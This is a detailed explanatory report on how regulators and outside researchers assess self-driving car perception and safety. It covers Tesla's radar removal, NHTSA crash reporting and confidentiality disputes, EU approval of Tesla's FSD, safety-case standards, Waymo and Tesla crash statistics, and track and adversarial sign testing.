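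Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* reports that Tesla engineers tried to talk Musk out of removing radar, warning that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes. It also quotes private messages in which Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". He objected that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar added more noise than information. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla on this subject, replies that high-resolution radar is now widely available. If so, Musk's reason for removing radar in 2021 is a much weaker reason for leaving it out now.

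Radar's physical advantage over cameras is greatest in fog. Car radar typically uses waves about 4 millimetres long, while fog droplets are around a hundredth of a millimetre across, so the waves mostly pass through the fog. Visible light has a wavelength far shorter than the droplets' width, and they scatter it strongly. Radar also doesn't depend on sunlight, so glare doesn't affect it. In the crashes where FSD lost or missed a vehicle ahead, radar would have been well suited to detecting that vehicle, though it would have been less suited to detecting a pedestrian.

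Both sides can cite measurements, but few of them test the point in dispute. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American crash-testing body, tested a Model 3 without radar in 2021 and restored the car's top safety award, but it tested automatic braking on a dry track in good visibility. Zhang and colleagues' simulations give each side some support. Their fused network did worse than lidar alone in heavy snow, while sun glare hurt their camera detector far more than their lidar detector. They didn't test radar or Tesla's network.

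Unnecessary braking continued after Tesla removed radar. The Washington Post counted 107 complaints about it from Tesla owners to NHTSA in three months around the end of 2021, compared with 34 in the previous 22 months. Tesla had changed much of its other software in that time, so the rise doesn't prove that cameras cause more false braking than radar did. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 that eventually covered 695,000 vehicles. It closed the case on the day it sent the July 2026 letter, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

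A car could use radar only to check its cameras. Repeated mismatches between the two would trigger a warning and gentle slowing, while a single echo from a bridge would have no effect. Much of the argument about radar instead treats it as an input to steering and braking, where a false echo can cause a false stop. Tesla could estimate the benefit of using radar as a check by driving radar-equipped test cars through fog and low sun, then measuring how much earlier the warnings came and how many extra false alarms occurred.

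Tesla's robotaxis have no driver to act on an early warning, so they have to slow down or stop by themselves when the cameras can't see. NHTSA's visibility investigation covers only the versions of FSD that a driver supervises. How the robotaxis decide that visibility is too poor to continue is *unknown*.

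## What must companies tell regulators, and what stays confidential?

No federal rule required Tesla to show that its robotaxis could recognise fog or glare before they carried passengers, so NHTSA had to request the information itself. In *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (2025), a letter dated May 8, the agency asked Tesla to describe its sensors and perception software, how it would decide that the cars were safe enough, and its plans for glare, fog, dust, rain and snow. The answers were due on June 19, three days before the service opened in Austin, but Tesla could open it even if the answers did not satisfy the agency.

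### Certification without a perception test

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards set by NHTSA, and the agency investigates vehicles that appear not to, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. The standards cover things like brakes, lights, mirrors and seat belts, but none tests whether an automated driving system (ADS) detects a child stepping out from behind a van. A 2024 standard for automatic emergency braking comes closest, with track tests that use pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness. But it covers only emergency braking in a few set situations, and NHTSA originally gave carmakers until 2029 to meet it.

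NHTSA has opened an inquiry into Tesla's self-certification of the Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals. The inquiry covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and began on September 3, 2026, the same day Tesla put the first few into commercial service in Austin. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla had certified that the cars meet all "applicable" standards, so the agency is examining which standards Tesla decided were inapplicable. One of them requires a foot control for the brakes (Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*), and the Cybercab doesn't appear to have one. *Tesla Officially Launches Cybercab And Is Immediately Hit With NHTSA Safety Probe* (DaSilva, 2026) reports Tesla's position that the rules on manual controls don't apply to the car.

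Zoox, whose robotaxi also has no steering wheel, asked NHTSA for an exemption and received one in July 2026. Stan (2026), in *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, notes that self-certification is the normal procedure and that the dispute is over whether a company can use it for a car without the controls the standards specify. NHTSA is proposing to drop the brake-pedal requirement for cars that only drive themselves, but the existing standards apply until that change is final.

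On September 10, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that it had to answer under oath. Penalties could reach $139 million, according to *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and the agency gave it until October 30. Rivers reports that Tesla's public response is a single sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA has the full answers, but outsiders can't see which standards Tesla considers inapplicable. It is hard to see how a competitor could use that legal position.

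The requests Rivers describes concern brakes, mirrors, turn signals and any temporary controls Tesla used for certification. If Tesla added a pedal and mirrors, most of this dispute would be resolved, but nobody outside the company would have been required to test the car's perception system.

NHTSA's main powers over perception are investigations and recalls, which apply once cars are on the road. On October 9, 2026, for example, the agency began evaluating a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner supported the claim with three links to video footage. The agency has yet to decide whether to investigate.

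### What triggers a crash report

Companies must also report certain crashes without waiting for a request, under NHTSA's Standing General Order. IIHS, the insurers' crash-testing institute, calls the order the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025.

| Deadline | Driver assistance (Level 2) | ADS (Levels 3 to 5) |
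|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, or a vehicle towed away |
| The 15th of the following month | No report | Property damage above $1,000, or less if the car hit another vehicle or object or was the only vehicle involved |

A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it began. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts as engagement. A company that doesn't report fully and truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

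The 2025 amendment reduced what companies must report. They no longer have to report a crash in which driver assistance was on and a car was towed away, if nobody was hurt and no airbag opened. A later Federal Register notice lists other changes, such as the damage threshold for minor ADS crashes and an end to monthly reports from companies with no crashes.

The duty to report begins only when a company has "notice" of a crash. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, but companies don't have to look for crashes. Consumer Reports (2026) objects that a carmaker can collect data from its cars for its own development and still not learn of serious crashes. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its BlueCruise system from social media two weeks after it happened, and of another when NTSB investigators called a month after the crash. Consumer Reports proposes requiring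 any company that is technically able to monitor its cars to identify and report crashes. Without such a rule, a carmaker whose cars transmit more crash data may report more crashes simply because it learns of more.

The form covers the place, the vehicle, its speed before the crash, injuries and damage. The form has no field for whether or when the system detected the other road user. A company might mention this in the narrative, a free-text account of the crash, but it may claim the narrative as confidential business information. The only other fields it may claim as confidential are the version of the driving system and whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions for which its maker designed the system).

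To claim confidentiality, the company has to mark the exact words in the narrative that it wants withheld and send NHTSA a letter justifying the claim. The public file then shows a redaction mark. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to the files under the previous version of the order, explains that the mark shows only that the company made a claim, which NHTSA may never have ruled on.

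### What Tesla withholds

In an analysis for Electrek, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found that Tesla filed nearly 4,000 driver-assistance reports, about 85 per cent of the total. Tesla withheld the narrative in 99.9 per cent of its reports, and the software version and operating-domain field in virtually all of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withheld essentially no narratives. By these figures, the public can read at most about 15 per cent of the industry's driver-assistance narratives.

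NHTSA's public files support the basic pattern, since they show a redaction mark in place of Tesla's narratives. A crash can have several reports, and a report can have several versions, so 4,000 reports may cover fewer than 4,000 crashes. Lambert writes that the redacted share was 99.9 per cent in every year since 2019. That can't be exact for a year with fewer than 1,000 reports, because a single public narrative would bring the share below 99.9 per cent. But the difference between Tesla and other carmakers is much too large for this imprecision to matter.

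Lambert's figures, including the 99.9 per cent, cover driver-assistance crashes, not robotaxi crashes. NHTSA lists crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS) in a separate file, where Waymo's narratives are public. Tesla withheld the narratives of its first robotaxi crashes in 2025 too.

The remaining fields can be enough to identify a crash. Lambert compares the city, vehicle, time and speed in Tesla's reports with police and press accounts. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two October 2025 crashes that Electrek identified this way, one in Florida and one in Arizona. In each, another vehicle hit a Tesla Model 3 that had stopped in a live freeway lane at night, and the Tesla's driver died. In both reports, Tesla gave a speed of 0 mph and confirmed that a driver-assistance system was engaged.

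The reason the cars stopped isn't public. The software may have detected an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a perception failure. The driver may have stopped responding to warnings, in which case the system is designed to slow the car to a stop, according to *Article 39*, Tesla's evidence page for European regulators. Or the driver may have switched the system off and braked; a system that was on 25 seconds earlier still counts as engaged. A sentence or two of narrative could rule out most of these explanations.

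Publishing every crash narrative would still reveal little about perception in general. Waymo's narratives are usually short accounts of who hit whom. They help outsiders choose which crashes to investigate, but seldom include what the sensors or software detected.

### The legal grounds for secrecy

Companies rely on the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The owner doesn't have to prove substantial competitive harm. NHTSA cites this case in the order and says it gives no assurance of privacy for any field except the three, which makes a claim for the others very hard to win.

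The ruling helps Tesla keep those three fields confidential. Tesla withholds nearly every narrative, which strengthens its argument that it customarily keeps them private. That GM and Ford are more open probably matters less, because the test concerns the owner's practice. But under a separate provision that Congress added in 2016, the agency can withhold a record only if it foresees some harm from disclosure.

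The Washington Post sued NHTSA for the missing information. In a 2025 filing in that case, Tesla argued that competitors could use it to judge how well each version of its hardware and software works and to count the crashes for each. This is a reasonable commercial concern, but owners could use the same count to see whether an update had made their cars safer. The argument is also much stronger for withholding the version field than for withholding a whole narrative. A statement that a car stopped in the centre lane and a lorry hit it reveals nothing about the network's design, and NHTSA tells companies to keep their confidentiality claims narrow. Tesla was still withholding the fields in September 2026.

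Federal vehicle-safety law also allows NHTSA to publish confidential material when it decides that doing so is necessary to reduce crashes. Consumer Reports wants a strong presumption that details of a crash on a public road are not confidential, but would still allow protection for real trade secrets.

### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

In the EU, an authority has to approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. Tesla also needed exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's approval law, an article meant for technology that doesn't fit existing rules. An applicant has to explain why the technology doesn't fit and show that it is at least as safe.

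According to Popa, the RDW kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request, treating its own reasoning as a commercial secret. Tesla published its own evidence, so outsiders can read Tesla's case but not the regulator's assessment of it.

That evidence includes 793,000 miles of driving by Tesla's engineering fleet in eight European countries, with no collision that Tesla attributes to the system. Tesla also ran more than 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six cities, each involving one feature such as a traffic light or crosswalk. The car passed 99.7 per cent of the crosswalk tests and 98.9 per cent of the 6,974 roundabout tests. It therefore failed about 77 roundabout tests, though Tesla counted none of those failures as safety-critical. The tests measure what the car did, so a car that slowed at a crosswalk passed whether its network had detected the pedestrian at 60 metres or at 20.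 The page also compares collision rates, but Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for weather, lighting or traffic density.

Tesla says it needs exemptions because a neural network learns to drive from examples and continuously computes the best path from probabilities. It calls this "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". The argument has some merit, because if a regulation prescribes each step of a lane change, engineers can't comply by editing a few lines of a learned network.

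But most of the five exemptions that Tesla requested have little to do with learning. Two let the car start manoeuvres by itself without asking the driver to keep hands on the wheel, provided that a camera can watch the driver. A third lets it start them even if the driver seems distracted. The other two relax limits on speed and on sideways acceleration, which ordinary software could enforce on any network's output. In a bend of radius *r*, the sideways acceleration at speed *v* is

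*a* = *v*² / *r*

To keep a car's sideways acceleration below 3 metres per second squared in a bend with a 25-metre radius, a program only has to hold the car's speed below about 31 km/h, regardless of how the network chose the path.

Tesla has since shown that it can apply such a limit. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the RDW approved Tesla's request to cut the margin by which the system may exceed a speed limit from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the maximum falls from 75 km/h to 55 km/h.

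The Dutch approval is provisional and applies only in the Netherlands unless other countries accept it. Nearly a dozen have accepted it, and Italy is the most populous of them to begin a rollout, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). EU-wide approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 per cent of the population.

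The EU vote on Tesla's driver-assistance software that many expected in October didn't happen. *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the technical committee had set aside just 25 minutes on October 6 for further discussion. The next meeting was moved from December 1 to December 15, so there was no result in early December. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister supports approval and that Tesla offered to rename the product. It is now called Tesla Assisted Driving (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

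The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that an unelected committee could decide behind closed doors based on one national approval. The committee's members see more than the public, because EU law requires the RDW to send the other countries a file with Tesla's reasons and test results. It is unknown whether they also receive the RDW's full assessment.

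### Rules for automated driving outside Washington

UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 driving on motorways, sets a minimum standard for perception, which American rules do not. A car that drives itself at up to 60 km/h must have a forward detection range of at least 46 metres, the distance it covers in 2.8 seconds at that speed, and test engineers check the range. The manufacturer gives the authority a formal description of the system. It can keep confidential analyses on its premises but must let the authority inspect them there. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles also combines documents, audits and tests. The EU's AI Act adds little because it leaves most requirements for vehicles to the approval rules.

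| Place | What the authority sees | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Safety documents and test results before approval, and reports of serious incidents afterwards | That an approval exists and what it covers, but rarely the assessment |
| UK, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Evidence for authorisation, then safety information while the cars are in use | An annual government report on performance, and findings of incident inspectors |
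| California | Permit applications, collision reports within ten days, and test data | Collision reports and test data, but only parts of some applications |
| China | Applications for approval, details of software updates, and accident reports | Lists of approved models and recall notices, but little about individual crashes |

The British law is the strictest about honesty, making it a crime for a company to give the government false safety information or leave out information that matters. Inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them rather than assign blame, much as the NTSB does. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how much it publishes.

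California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has long published more about self-driving cars than most authorities, including yearly counts of how often human drivers took over during testing. The counts are a poor measure of how well a car's perception works, because companies have different criteria for when a driver should take over. In 2025 the DMV proposed replacing them with more detailed reports on system failures, stranded cars and hard braking, and requiring applicants to submit a safety case. The state's rules apply only to Levels 3 to 5 of automation, so these reports don't cover Tesla customers' use of driver assistance.

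After someone requested Waymo's California permit application, Waymo sued in 2022 to keep parts of it confidential, including how its cars handle certain emergencies and how it analyses collisions. A Sacramento judge sided with Waymo. The DMV had already seen the material, so the ruling affected only public access to it.

In China, the industry ministry decides which car models may use automated driving systems on public roads. It approved the first two Level 3 cars in December 2025. A national standard that took effect in 2026 requires new cars with such systems to record crash data. Investigators can use the recordings, but carmakers don't have to publish them.

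### What a safety case must contain

Two standards deal more directly with machine-learned perception. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, sets out what a safety case for an automated vehicle should cover. Such a case might include the claim that the car detects pedestrians emerging from behind parked vehicles early enough to stop from 25 mph. The standard's principal author was Philip Koopman, the engineer who analysed the Cruise crash.

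To support this claim, the developer would need to explain which kinds of road user the network can recognise and why that list is sufficient. It would also need rates of missed and false detections in the conditions where the car will drive, and evidence that the training data cover those conditions and that the test data are separate. If the argument relies on lidar to detect what the cameras miss, the developer has to consider what could make both fail at once. Retraining the network can invalidate earlier results, so the case has to cover updates too.

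UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking their assumptions after launch, using measurements called safety performance indicators. Suppose a safety case assumes that the car detects a pedestrian too late in no more than 1 in 10,000 encounters. In 30,000 encounters the developer should then expect at most three late detections on average. If the cars record nine, the probability of getting that many or more by chance is

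P(*X* ≥ 9) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁸ e⁻³ 3ᵏ / *k*! ≈ 0.004

The assumption is therefore probably wrong, and the developer has to revise the case or the car, even if nobody has been hurt. The method depends on noticing late detections, for instance by having a larger network review the recordings.

ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification from December 2024, covers the AI components of road vehicles. Developers who follow it turn a goal for the whole car, such as not hitting pedestrians, into requirements for a network, such as detecting a pedestrian within a certain number of frames. They then specify what data the network needs, check the collection and labelling, analyse how the network's errors could cause harm, and use the results to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

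Neither standard sets a pass mark for detection. One developer could justify missing a distant pedestrian in one frame in ten because the car has many more frames in which to react, while another might need a much lower miss rate because its car drives faster. This flexibility makes sense for such different designs, but readers can learn little from a statement of compliance without the numbers behind it.

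American federal law doesn't require companies to follow either standard. In its May 2025 letter, NHTSA had to ask Tesla whether it followed UL 4600 and whether it used a safety case. UL 4600 calls for an independent assessment of the evidence by someone outside the development team. A company could comply with both standards without publishing that evidence, the assessor's conclusions, or any detection rates.

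## Can outsiders judge safety without seeing inside the system?

A company could keep all of its perception evidence private and still run safe cars. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road-safety offices, argues in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge driverless cars by "consistent data collected over millions of miles", not by a viral video or one incident. Insurers judge human drivers in much the same way, by their claims rather than by how their brains process a street. A dangerous weakness in a network should eventually raise the crash count, whatever its cause.

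### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes the most detailed comparison. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, whoever was at fault.

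| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Pedestrian crash with injury | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist crash with injury | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle crash with injury | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The gap is too large to be luck, because a count of three is consistent with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85 per cent below the human figure.

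The human figures come from police records in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent.

Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and the human drivers it compares them with. Comparing Waymo's rate with a national rate that counts crashes would make its cars look almost twice as bad as they are, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles.

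Waymo's researchers did this analysis using methods they had published in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the list of crashes and rerun the analysis. The insurers' institute, IIHS, has also made an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the narratives of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Of the 159 crashes that they judged would or might have been reported, 64 involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles by the end of 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95 per cent confidence interval 60 to 75).

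The two analyses find similar improvements but use different baselines for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS baseline is 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Most of the rest probably arises because IIHS used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets its cars use. IIHS also excluded Waymo's minor crashes, so it found 76 per cent fewer injury crashes there, compared with Waymo's 90 per cent. Combining Waymo's crash count with the IIHS baseline would give a reduction of only about 47 per cent.

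IIHS checked the crashes but had to use Waymo's mileage figures without checking them. Its sample was also too small to judge safety for pedestrians and cyclists, the road users who depend most on good perception. There was one crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, and the cyclist crash rate could have been anything from 62 per cent lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's newer and larger counts are much more informative about these crashes.

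Some of the benefit has little to do with driving. Nearly half of the 64 cars were empty, so fewer people could get hurt. Empty cars can't be the main explanation, because airbags open in an empty Waymo too and airbag crashes fell just as much. Waymo's cars are also newer than average. A study by the insurer Swiss Re, done with Waymo and covering 25 million miles, found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for all human-driven cars and 90 per cent fewer than for recent models.

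This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed much less than people do on these streets. It is weaker evidence about their perception, because a car with ordinary perception could still crash less than the average driver by eliminating speeding and drunk driving. Waymo's smallest reduction, 48 per cent, was in front-to-rear crashes, which account for 88 of its 183 injury crashes. In the IIHS sample, the Waymo was usually the car in front. Some of those cars may have braked for something that wasn't there, but a crash count doesn't separate those cases from crashes caused by an inattentive driver behind.

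### Tesla's collision rates

In its evidence for European regulators, Tesla compares Full Self-Driving (Supervised) with Teslas that people drove themselves, with features such as automatic emergency braking available. These are collisions per million miles in which an airbag or similar restraint went off, in North America from January to October 2025:

| Road | FSD (Supervised) | Driven manually | Difference |
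|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |

Tesla says it spent several months auditing the data with the Dutch vehicle authority. It also compares FSD with older Teslas that have no active safety features. The reductions in that comparison are much larger (71 to 90 per cent), but part of the difference is due to the age of the cars.

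Splitting the data by road type was right, because FSD drove 63 per cent of its miles on highways, where crashes are rare, compared with 46 per cent for manual drivers. Combining all roads would give a reduction of 61 per cent, but this would fall to 49 per cent if manual drivers had used the same mix of roads as FSD.

Tesla lists four more factors that it couldn't control for: traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day, and how complicated the driving was. These could matter as much as road type. Suppose bad weather triples the crash rate for everyone, and FSD is no safer than a human. If drivers use FSD so selectively that bad weather makes up 5 per cent of its miles but 20 per cent of manual miles, FSD will appear 21 per cent safer:

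(0.95 + 3 × 0.05) / (0.80 + 3 × 0.20) = 0.79

The true bias could be smaller or larger than this, and Tesla itself warns against reading its comparison as proof of cause.

The supervising driver is a bigger problem for judging how well the software perceives the road. When a driver brakes in time for a pedestrian the cameras missed, no collision enters the data. Outside estimates imply that drivers had to step in for safety about every 2,000 miles in the version before version 15. If even one in 100 of those moments would otherwise have set off an airbag, the software alone would have had 5 such collisions per million miles, about 25 times the rate Tesla reports. The published rate measures the software and the driver together, so it can't be applied to a robotaxi with no driver.

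Tesla's definition of a collision also leaves out most pedestrians. A crash counts if a restraint goes off or the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. When a car of mass *M* hits a person of mass *m* at speed *v*, its own speed changes by roughly

Δ*v* = *mv* / (*M* + *m*)

An 1,800-kilogram car that hits an 80-kilogram adult at 48 km/h slows by only about 2 km/h from the impact. The collision could kill the person and still fall below the threshold, unless it set off a restraint.

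### How many miles are enough?

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to prove themselves by driving alone. If the true death rate is *λ* per mile, the chance of no deaths in *N* miles is about e^(−*λN*). Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

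*λ* = −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N*

The American rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing that a system matches it takes 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles without a death. One death raises the distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Measuring the rate to within 20 per cent takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites other estimates of 5 to 30 billion miles to show an improvement, but criticises them for using a bell-curve approximation that works badly when crashes are few.

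Kalra and Paddock correctly thought that developers couldn't drive such distances before releasing their cars. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles, but it did so by carrying passengers, so the evidence that was supposed to inform the decision to release the cars came after that decision.

With no deaths, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, the same as the American rate for 2025 reported in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. But Waymo's record includes a death if one counts every crash regardless of fault, as Waymo does for other outcomes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died.

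The national rate is also a poor match for city streets, and it changes over time. It fell to 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, which would raise the 275 million miles needed to 294 million. Human drivers in the IIHS study, which excluded freeways, were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, and compared with that rate, 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough. Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for deaths because it considers its mileage too low for a significant one. Instead, it cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is evidence about perception only to the extent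 that the simulation accurately reproduced what the sensors would have detected.

### Why past miles may not describe the next car

The 3/*N* formula applies only if the same car keeps driving in the same conditions. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every eight weeks, each version covers 32 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the upper bound on that version's death rate is 9.4 per 100 million miles, more than eight times the human rate.

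Miles driven on older software are still useful evidence, because most of the software usually stays the same. How useful they are depends on what changed, which outsiders rarely know. Tesla's airbag collision rate on urban collector roads fell by 43 per cent from 2024 to 2025, so the 2024 figure would have been a bad guide to the 2025 software. Updates can also make the driving worse. The release that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses produced no reported collision, so it could hardly have shown up in the injury figures.

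A new city raises a similar difficulty. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which its table gives as a reduction of 100 per cent. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 15 per cent of the time. Waymo (2025) had earlier left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparison because its cars had driven too few miles there.

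Safety is hardest to judge in rare conditions. If one mile in 1,000 is foggy, Waymo has driven about 271,000 miles in fog. Even if there were no deaths in those miles, that would show only that the death rate in fog is below 1,100 per 100 million miles. None of Waymo's current cities gets much snow, and its comparison with human drivers still excludes freeways.

All these calculations depend on mileage, which no federal rule requires companies to report. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that other driverless companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't work out how often their cars crash. IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

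### Testing the cars from outside

Testers can repeatedly push a dummy into a car's path on a track instead of waiting for crashes. In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested the pedestrian braking of four saloons, including a Tesla Model 3. At 20 mph in daylight, the cars avoided an adult dummy crossing the road in 40 per cent of runs. When a child-sized dummy came out from between two parked cars, they hit it in 89 per cent of runs. The systems were ineffective at night.

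Such tests can also uncover faults that no one would predict from a diagram. In 2025 IIHS published tests of three popular cars at 25 mph with dummies in different clothing. The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy in more than 80 per cent of runs, while the Subaru avoided it in all but one. Reflective strips, which road workers wear to be noticed by drivers, seemed to make the dummy harder for the Honda and the Mazda to recognise. The researchers found this without access to the software, but they couldn't say what in the software caused it.

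Both tests concerned automatic emergency braking, a much simpler product than a robotaxi. A larger Chinese test came closer to automated driving. In July 2025 the car site Dongchedi ran 36 models with driver assistance through staged hazards, some of them on a closed stretch of real motorway. Two Teslas each passed five of the six motorway situations. The Aito M9 and Denza Z9GT, which have lidar, each passed three, and Xiaomi's SU7 passed one. Critics questioned whether conditions were the same for every car.

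A single pass or fail is weak evidence in any case. If a car avoids the dummy in all of *n* runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

with 95 per cent confidence, which is 45 per cent after five runs and 9.5 per cent after 30. Track tests are good at finding gross faults. They can't establish that a car fails once in 10,000 encounters, which is the sort of rate that matters for a robotaxi. And a tester can buy a Tesla, but nobody can buy a Waymo.

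### Research detectors and production cars

Researchers without access to a production network often study an open one instead, and the results may not carry over. The clearest evidence comes from altered traffic signs. Many papers have shown that small changes to a sign can make an open detector miss or misread it. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Ningfei Wang and colleagues tested such methods on commercially available cars. Some worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most didn't transfer, and overall success was far lower than the original papers suggest.

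One likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. Suppose an altered sign escapes detection in 90 per cent of frames, which would be an impressive result in a paper that scores single images. Over 30 independent frames, the chance that the system misses it every time is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. Consecutive frames aren't independent, so the real chance is higher, but a per-image score still overstates the danger.

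In 2020 the security company McAfee reported that slightly altering a 35 mph sign made the Mobileye camera in production Teslas from 2016 read it as 85. A newer Mobileye camera didn't make the mistake in McAfee's limited tests. Without that second test, readers could not have known whether newer cameras had the same fault.

Studies of which pedestrians get detected have the same limitation. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019), Benjamin Wilson, Judy Hoffman and Jamie Morgenstern divided the pedestrians in a public driving dataset by skin tone and found that standard detectors were about 5 points less accurate for people with darker skin. Time of day and partly hidden bodies didn't explain the gap. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Xinyue Li and colleagues later tested eight pedestrian detectors on 8,311 images and found that the miss rate was 20 percentage points higher for children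 than for adults. The paper's first version, from 2023, also reported a 7.5-point gap for darker skin, but the later version emphasizes age.

These gaps are *shown in research*, but they would probably differ in a robotaxi, which has lidar, many frames of each person and far more training data. Lidar measures shape and distance, so a gap that comes from low contrast in a photograph might disappear. The age gap is harder to dismiss because a child 1.1 metres tall covers about a third fewer rows of pixels than a 1.7-metre adult at the same distance and returns fewer laser echoes.

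It is unknown whether Waymo's or Tesla's cars detect children later than adults, and crash data won't settle the question soon. Seven pedestrian injury crashes in 271 million miles is an excellent record, but seven crashes are too few to reveal differences by age, skin tone and lighting.

### What secrecy prevents

Engineers at other companies can't learn what to fix from a low crash rate. After seven Waymos drove between the cones of a closed freeway lane, other developers could have tested whether their own networks would do the same if they'd had the recordings, but they had only a recall report that left unclear whether perception had failed. In aviation, by contrast, investigators routinely publish enough about an accident for other airlines and manufacturers to check their own aircraft.

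Outsiders also can't check whether a software fix works, as the dispute over Waymo's school-bus update shows. A regulator with access to the software could replay the old recordings through the new version, but that would have the same limits as Uber's replay after the Tempe crash.

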